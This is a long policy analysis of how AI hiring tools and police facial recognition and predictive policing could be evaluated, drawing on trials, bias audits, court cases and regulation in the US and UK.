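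About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so for every 10,000 people invited, the 2,500 who finished would spend roughly 1,500 unpaid hours on it. A human interviewer would have to spend those hours too, which is why employers limit how many people they interview. AI removes that reason for limiting interviews, but each one still takes up an applicant's time.

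*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to a recorded interview with no interviewer present, a live online interview or no interview. The recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and the live one reduced it by 17. The recorded interview put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete it.

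Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the interviews separately. The share of women was over ten percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over seven points higher. A committee would have to look at both stages, because higher scores don't help women who dropped out before the scoring.

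The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting which applicants would be in work a year later and how senior they would be. This is the best available evidence that such a tool can pick out good applicants, but it is about their careers in general, not their performance in the job they applied for.

### The applicants an employer never sees again

The selective labels problem is acute in hiring because an employer sees only how the people it hires perform. Suppose a company hires 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them do well. Its records would look the same whether 90 or 600 of the other 900 would have done just as well. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, about nine in ten applicants in each group received no offer, so even a trial of that size cannot show how many suitable people either method missed.

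Avery and colleagues partly got around this by looking up applicants' later careers on LinkedIn. But most of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the AI tool they tested. If some of the employers that later hired these applicants also used it, the scores would predict applicants' careers partly because the scores had helped determine those careers.

If the company instead hired 50 people at random from those the AI would have rejected, and 30 did well, it could estimate that 60% of all those the AI would have rejected were suitable, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. Few employers would volunteer for this, but one that hires hundreds of people a year, many of whom soon leave, could do it more easily than most. A cheaper option is to send a random sample of low scorers to a recruiter who does not know their scores, but that would show only whether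 the recruiter agrees with the AI.

### Names, adverts and model versions

Researchers can test for discrimination without knowing who would have done the job well, by changing only the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical applications and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

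A small gap between groups can hide a larger inconsistency. For the model with the 3.01-point gap, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, changing the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Some of these changes favoured the Black applicant and others the white one, so they largely cancelled out in the average. Someone turned down because of her name has good reason to complain even if a person in the other group was turned down for the same reason.

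Gao and colleagues gave the models each job's title, employer, location and date, but not the text of the advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the advert text given to six models. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female applicants, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of applicants who were not white. Much of this depended on explicitly telling the model the applicant's sex or race, which a sensible employer would avoid. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does. The specification that an appraisal covers should therefore include the adverts, along with the model version and instructions.

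### The four-fifths rule

American regulators usually start with selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring step attracts scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If the AI interview passes 20% of men and 14% of women, the ratio is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold.

Investigators also check whether the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the gap of six percentage points is about 3.6 standard errors, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. With 100 of each, the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the same ratio would be weak evidence of a real difference.

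The ratio does not show whether the tool predicts job performance. A lottery, which predicts nothing about performance, would have a ratio close to 1.0. A tool may fail the rule while selecting for a skill the job needs, or pass it while rejecting the best applicants in every group. The ratio also leaves out the comparator, which here is the recruiters whom the AI replaces. Their ratio might have been 0.60.

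It can also miss people who drop out. Suppose the company invites 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 450 men and 400 women complete the interview, and the AI advances 20% of each group. The ratio is 1.0 among those who finished but 0.89 among those invited (80 women against 90 men).

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a test of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on such software for hiring decisions have needed an independent bias audit from the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that they use the software. For each group defined by sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor calculates either the share selected or the share scoring above the median, and then the ratios between groups. The law sets no pass mark, does not cover age or disability, and does not require evidence that the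 software works or improves on human screening.

In 2024, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its recruiters have enough discretion to put its software outside the rules. Outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but it has to find the violations first. The State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. An appraisal body that waited for complaints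 about violations would probably do no better at finding them.

Audits that pool data from a vendor's customers can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and models compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the paper examined each position separately, as US guidelines require, about 11% of the positions it could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

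### The same rejection everywhere

When many employers buy from the same vendor, the same suitable applicants can be rejected by all of them, a harm that even a separate audit of every position would miss. Suppose five employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, and 10,000 suitable people apply to all five. If the tools make independent mistakes, about three people are rejected by all five employers (10,000 × 0.2⁵). If the employers all use the same model with the same cut-off, 2,000 people are rejected by all five. An appraisal of any one employer would find the same 20% error rate in both cases.

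Bommasani and colleagues found signs of this in the pymetrics data. The vendor used 42 of its models at more than one company, so a rejection by one of these models at one company meant a rejection at the others. The vendor could also reuse a person's game results for 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

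Part of the difference may reflect weaker applicants, whom separate human recruiters would also tend to reject. Bommasani and colleagues answer this with data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the applicants were fictitious, and the researchers had little reason to make any of them unsuitable for every job. The comparison therefore probably overstates how independently human recruiters judge real applicants.

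Bommasani and colleagues ran a more informative simulation, which put every applicant through every model. Each person got at least one recommendation, so by the vendor's own measure everyone was suitable for something. But applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much harm this does overall. If employers rank applicants in the same order and each hires the best person still available, the second employer hires the next person on the list. As many people find work as before, although they may be different people. This argument is strong when employers fill a fixed number of posts from a ranking. It is weaker when they apply a fixed cut-off, as pymetrics did in the analysis, because someone below the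 cut-off stays below it however many others have found jobs. Even if the number of jobs is unchanged, it matters whether rejections are spread across many people or fall repeatedly on the same ones.

An appraisal body would need to know how many employers use the same model and how often several of them reject the same people. It could only learn this by studying the vendor as well as the employer.

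### What a committee could recommend

On this evidence, a committee could reasonably allow the first arrangement, with a recruiter making every decision, for a limited time and only for high-volume customer service jobs. Jabarian himself thinks that today's voice agents are best suited to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth. The evidence generation plan would need to include:

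- performance and retention after a year, with some applicants still randomly assigned to human interviewers
- completion and selection rates for each group and each position, counted from the invitation
- tests with paired names on every new version of the model
- a second review of a random sample of rejected applicants
- figures from the vendor on people who fail at several of its customers.

When applicants can choose a human interviewer as a safeguard, employers can treat the choice itself as a signal. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. The company could offer the choice and hide from recruiters which applicants had made one, as long as it assigns some applicants at random.

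The second arrangement should stay in research. The company could score applicants without using the scores in its decisions, and hire some low scorers to see how they do. Avery and colleagues' results make such a study worthwhile, but nobody yet knows how many suitable people an automatic cut-off would reject.

Nobody could currently make the company follow this advice. A law could forbid vendors to switch on automatic rejection before a favourable appraisal. Enforcement would be most practical against vendors because a few of them supply thousands of employers, which is also how one model can shut people out everywhere. Workday, whose software screens applicants, says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Employers that configure their own models would escape the rule.

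### The case for discrimination law

Discrimination law and audits are a serious alternative. The law already covers most employers, has no assessment queue and can compensate the people harmed. In the United States, once applicants show that a hiring practice puts their group at a disadvantage, the employer generally has to show that the practice is related to the job. A court can therefore consider whether the practice is job-related, which the four-fifths rule leaves out. States are also closing loopholes. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

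*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of this approach. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, after more than 100 rejections by employers that used Workday's software. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to bring age claims together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims under California law, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to split up the age claims and to refuse to let other applicants sue as a group. Workday argues that its customers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

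The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. A claim against a vendor can cover hundreds of employers at once, which is an advantage over appraising a single deployment. But after almost four years, the two sides still disagree about whom the AI scored. Workday also says the data disclosed in the case contain no ages, which would make an age claim hard to test. An evidence plan would have required records of who was scored and how old they were from the start.

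Colorado has chosen to give applicants more information. In May 2026 it replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, and *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out its main duties. Employers must tell applicants when they use automated systems in important decisions. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the system's role and how to ask for a human review. Applicants can correct wrong data but cannot sue under the law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

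Enforcement may start slowly. The attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw wrote the comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants at least another year to comply. Enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier law, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

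In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) doubts that civil rights law is enough on its own, partly because companies can keep their algorithms secret. She proposes codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers within companies. Whistleblowers could expose a tool that a vendor knew to be biased, but they could not help much where nobody had measured the errors, which seems to be usually the case in hiring.

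Discrimination law is the better remedy for an applicant whom an employer rejected because of her race or age, and an appraisal should not take it away. But a tool that turned down good applicants of every race, sex and age at the same rate could pass a New York audit and give nobody grounds for a discrimination claim. Appraisers would at least try to count the good applicants it turned down.

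## Policing: a trial run of the method

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people who pass a camera and compares them with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used the technology operationally since 2020, so an appraisal would start late but could use figures from actual deployments.

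The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a recent case describes three uses that the Met's policy allows. Officers can set up cameras at hotspots for crime or missing people, at major events and important infrastructure, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear. Each use needs its own appraisal, because the people scanned and the chance of finding someone differ. The scope of an appraisal for crime hotspots might look like this.

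| Part of the scope | Definition |
|---|---|
| People scanned | Everyone who passes the cameras, with separate results by race, sex and age |
| People on the watchlist | Those the police are seeking, grouped by reason, such as a warrant or a breach of court conditions |
| Technology | A named software version, its match threshold, the size and make-up of the watchlist, and the officers who respond |
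| Comparators | The same officers looking for the same people without the software, and the same money spent on other policing |
| Outcomes for policing | Extra arrests and charges, crime prevented, officers' time and total cost |
| Outcomes for the public | Wrongful stops and arrests, and people deterred from lawful protest |

### Faces, alerts and mistakes

In 2025 the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force counted 12 false alerts that year, or about one for every 290,000 faces (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 1,010 alerts were correct, so at most about 1.2% of alerts (12 of 1,022) were false.

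That percentage depends on both the software and how many wanted people walk past. If the cameras had correctly recognised only 12 people among the 3.5 million, half of the same software's alerts would have been wrong.

Two recent trials show how much results depend on the crowd being scanned. In Croydon, south London, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts for 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (Metropolitan Police) reports 470,000 faces scanned, 173 arrests and one false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a £320,000 trial by London's rail police that scanned over 500,000 faces and also produced one false match, but led to no arrests directly from the technology. The false alert rates were almost the same, so anyone appraising the trials on those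 rates alone would have judged them equally successful.

### The threshold and race

The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed suspects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off using video of 401 actors and police cadets walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory ran the test with 180,000 images, but the table scales the false alert rates to a watchlist of 18,000.

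| Match threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 | None seen |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 | None seen |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 | None seen |
| 63 | 83% | None seen | None seen | None seen |

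With this watchlist, the laboratory judged the software inequitable at a threshold of 50 but equitable at 55, where the differences between groups were not statistically significant. However, there were only seven false alerts at 55, and one participant accounted for all of those among the 60 Black women. Seven errors are too few to show that the software treats the groups equally. With a watchlist of 1,800, the false alert rate for Black women at a threshold of 50 falls to about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory considers the software equitable. A recommendation would therefore have to set both the threshold and the maximum size of the watchlist.

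The Met uses a different product, made by NEC. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested it against 178,000 images. At a threshold of 0.56, 33 participants had false alerts and 22 of them were Black, although Black participants made only 29% of the walks past the cameras. At 0.64 nobody had a false alert, but the software recognised only 79% of the people it should have. The Met says it never goes below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, so it avoids the settings with the clearest racial imbalance but probably misses about one in five of the wanted people who walk past.

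Some imbalance may remain. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that no imbalance was statistically significant. The claim about significance is hard to accept without knowing the ethnic mix of the people scanned. If 30% of them were Black, the chance of eight or more such alerts out of ten would be below 0.2%. It would exceed 5% only if about half of them were Black. The watchlist may also contribute to the imbalance, because one with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more people to be mistaken for. The risk to any one person is very low, but an appraisal should report both the risk and how unequally it falls.

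Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke to six of those ten people and did not stop the other four. The Met stresses that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. A wrongful stop can still be serious. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to an image of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints.

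Laboratory results may also overstate how many wanted people the cameras find. When Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's system in the street, it correctly identified only about half of the people on a watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. False alerts were extremely rare, but the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Essex Police paused its use of the cameras after the study. The force says in *LFR understanding the results* (2026) that neither this study nor the laboratory's found that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. For the laboratory's test, that is true at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 or below.

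None of these results applies to searches of stored photographs after a crime, which need a separate appraisal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches. One woman who was eight months pregnant spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The British government has asked the police inspectorate to examine a search system in which testers found bias, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

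### Arrests and crime prevented

Arrests are the Met's main evidence of benefit, but an arrest counts as a benefit of the cameras only if the police would not soon have found the person without them. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so the cameras clearly helped. Officers might soon have found other people on the list by visiting their homes.

A police force could measure the difference by randomly putting half of 400 people wanted for less serious offences on the camera watchlist, while continuing ordinary enquiries for all of them. If officers arrested 60 of the 200 people on the watchlist within three months and 45 of the 200 who were not, the cameras would have added 15 arrests, not 60.

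The Met's figure of one arrest every 35 minutes also leaves out how many officers were deployed. At that rate, 173 arrests took about 101 hours. If each operation involved 15 officers, each arrest took almost nine officer-hours, not counting time spent preparing watchlists or processing suspects.

The evidence on crime is weaker. The Met reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither gives figures for a comparison area. If crime had fallen by 8% in similar town centres without cameras, the cameras could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of the Croydon fall. In Essex, the Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns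 against the technology. The study could have missed a small effect, but a committee could not count the Croydon fall as a benefit of the cameras.

The other comparator, hot spots policing, is fairly hard to beat. It means sending extra patrols to small areas with a lot of crime, and it is one of the best-tested methods the police have. Braga, Turchan and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of it in 2019 and found noteworthy reductions in crime in 62 of 78 tests. If cameras catch more wanted people but prevent less crime than patrols would for the same money, the choice depends on how much the public values bringing existing suspects to court.

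Deterrence from protest is the hardest outcome to measure. The Met cites 80% support for the cameras among Londoners, but a minority could still stay home from protests because of them. If cameras kept 2% of people away from a march of 50,000, a thousand people would miss the protest, and their absence would not appear in police records. Researchers could tell randomly chosen supporters of a cause that the police plan to use cameras, then compare their attendance with that of supporters who weren't told. Until someone does this, the committee should list the effect as unknown rather than zero.

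### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Police already make such forecasts by hand, so the comparator is usually an analyst's map.

In 2012, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, ran a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. Three police districts received monthly maps of predicted property crime, and three used conventional maps of recent crimes. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) reported no statistically significant difference in property crime after about seven months. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Commanders also failed to hold the monthly planning meetings that were part of the programme, which made the trial a poor test of the software, though it gave a realistic picture of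 how a police force might use it.

The Los Angeles trial was more encouraging. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) chose at random each day whether officers received an algorithm's map or an analyst's. In Los Angeles and in a parallel test in Kent, England, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Patrols that followed the algorithm were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. But the 7.4% comes from how crime varied with the time officers spent in the marked areas, and that time was not randomised. Some of the researchers also had a stake in PredPol, the company that sold the method.

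In 2013, Chicago's police used a model to list 426 people it rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or murder, but were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers could not assign people to the list at random, so hidden differences between the groups may explain part of this. They suspected that officers were using the list to find suspects after shootings, although the programme was meant to prevent shootings.

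Most of these early systems are no longer used. Chicago dropped its list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. That year the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. Low hit rates are expected when predicting rare events in small areas, but the software would be worth buying only if its hit rate were higher than that of an analyst's map. Since February 2025 the EU has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will offend. The ban does not cover forecasts about places. In August 2025 the UK government announced that it wanted an AI crime map covering England and Wales by 2030.

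### When the police create the data

A forecast based on police records can confirm itself. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and residents of each report 40 crimes a week. A patrol finds another ten each week in whichever neighbourhood it is sent to, and a forecasting model sends it to the one with more recorded crime. By chance, the northern neighbourhood starts with one more crime on record, so the patrol goes there. The north then records 50 crimes that week and the south 40, so the patrol goes north again. After a year the north has 521 more recorded crimes than the south, 520 of them because of the patrol. An evaluator who checked the forecasts against police records would find them right every week.

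Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The study simulated drug policing, whereas the Los Angeles trial covered burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between that trial's algorithm days and analyst days. But the analysts also worked from police records, so both methods could share the same bias.

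Developers can reduce the problem by leaving crimes that only patrols discovered out of their data, and evaluators can reduce it by using victim surveys. Facial recognition needs a similar rule. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and 61% of the offences behind the pilot's arrests took place there. If the force counted those arrests as new evidence that Croydon is a hotspot, it would be using the cameras' results to help justify deploying them there again.

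### What policing has borrowed from health

British policing already has some of what HTA requires. In 2013 the government set up the What Works Network, a group of bodies that collect evidence for public services. The network includes NICE, and its centre for crime reduction is run by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The College's online toolkit summarises systematic reviews of measures such as street lighting and hot spots policing.

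The toolkit rates each measure on a scale called EMMIE, which Johnson, Tilley and Bowers introduced in 2015. The letters stand for five questions, which would suit facial recognition well:

- **Effect:** do the cameras reduce crime?
- **Mechanism:** do they work by removing offenders or by frightening them away?
- **Moderators:** where do they work, given that Croydon produced 173 arrests and the railway none?
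- **Implementation:** what threshold, watchlist and staffing do they need?
- **Economics:** what do they cost, compared with the benefits?

Police forces do not have to act on a rating. Hunter, May and Hough evaluated the centre on the College's behalf in 2017 and found growing interest in research among senior officers but less change in the lower ranks. There is little evidence of how often the toolkit has altered a particular decision. Unlike a NICE committee's guidance, the toolkit contains no recommendations on whether forces should buy a named product.

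The ethics committee in the West Midlands comes closer. Since 2019 its independent members have reviewed the force's data projects, published their advice and asked developers to come back with better answers. One project aimed to predict who would commit gun or knife violence for the first time. In 2020 its developers discovered a coding error. The model's estimated accuracy in the West Midlands fell from as much as 75% to between 14% and 19%, according to *Police built an AI to predict violent crime. It was seriously flawed* (Burgess, 2020). The committee unanimously refused to support further work on the project in that form, and the tool never went into use.

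In that case the force's decision matched the committee's advice, but the developers had already found the fault themselves and had little left to defend. The committee only advises, so the chief constable can go ahead without its support. It also has no budget to commission the kind of outside assessment that NICE receives. Still, the case shows that a police force can let outsiders review an unfinished system in public, which few private employers would do.

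### From *Bridges* to a new law

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned him in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, for three reasons. Its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its data protection assessment was inadequate. It had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable but did not accept as an excuse for the force. The judges did not ban the technology, and they rejected the argument that its use on Bridges had been disproportionate.

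The Met then wrote a more detailed policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged that too, and lost in April 2026. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) held that the policy now limits officers' discretion clearly enough. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness because they were not deciding its merits as a policing tool, so a court can find a use lawful without anyone having shown that it works.

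On 4 November 2026 the government announced new legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police, and a single independent oversight body. Police would be able to use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. The technology would need independent testing for bias, and the regulator could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Ministers are also spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

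These plans resemble licensing more than HTA, because nothing announced so far requires a comparison with other ways to spend the money. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the regulator for this field, noticed the gap. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plans but asked who would determine "the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications". The Police Reform Bill had not yet reached Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

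### Legislation first, or appraisal?

There is a strong case that Parliament should authorise coercive uses before any committee appraises them. The police can scan people who have no way to refuse, and stop them because of the result. A body of experts has no mandate to decide whether the state should have that power over citizens. A committee also needs to know what the law allows before it can start. It cannot estimate the benefit of a watchlist without knowing whether the list may include only people wanted for serious crimes or also witnesses and protesters. And if an appraisal came first, ministers could present a favourable result as permission. Big Brother Watch complains in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition has already spread without any specific legislation.

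The first reason to appraise before legislating is that Parliament would otherwise not know what the technology achieves. MPs might approve a power because of an arrest count, or forbid a use that prevents a lot of violence. Legislation is also slow. More than six years after *Bridges*, Parliament has still not passed an Act, and the police have scanned millions of faces in that time. An appraisal in 2021 might have produced the comparison areas that Croydon lacks. Once Parliament has granted a power, the police also have less reason to cooperate with a study that might show they don't need it.

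Both arguments are right about part of the process, because gathering evidence does not always require coercion. The laboratory's tests used actors and cadets who had agreed to take part. Researchers can run such tests before any legislation, and MPs can use the results. But the law should come before routine use on the public. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) proposes an Act with general rules and safeguards, and secondary legislation with detailed rules for specific uses. The Act could make a favourable appraisal a condition of each use. Parliament would then decide which purposes are permissible, and the committee would decide whether a given system serves them well enough.

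If Parliament passed such an Act, a committee could reasonably allow cameras for a limited time where intelligence suggests that a particular dangerous suspect will appear. Finding someone is more likely there, and an officer checks the match before any arrest. The conditions should include a fixed threshold and watchlist size, a published record of every stop, broken down by race, and an independent count of arrests that would not have happened without the cameras.

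Cameras at crime hotspots should be used only in research until a trial with comparison areas shows an effect on crime. Under that advice, the Met would have to stop routine deployments like those in Croydon, which it has said it will continue. The rail police would need a good reason to spend another £320,000. The committee should not consider a list like Chicago's unless Parliament has first decided that the police may single people out based on a model's predictions about them.
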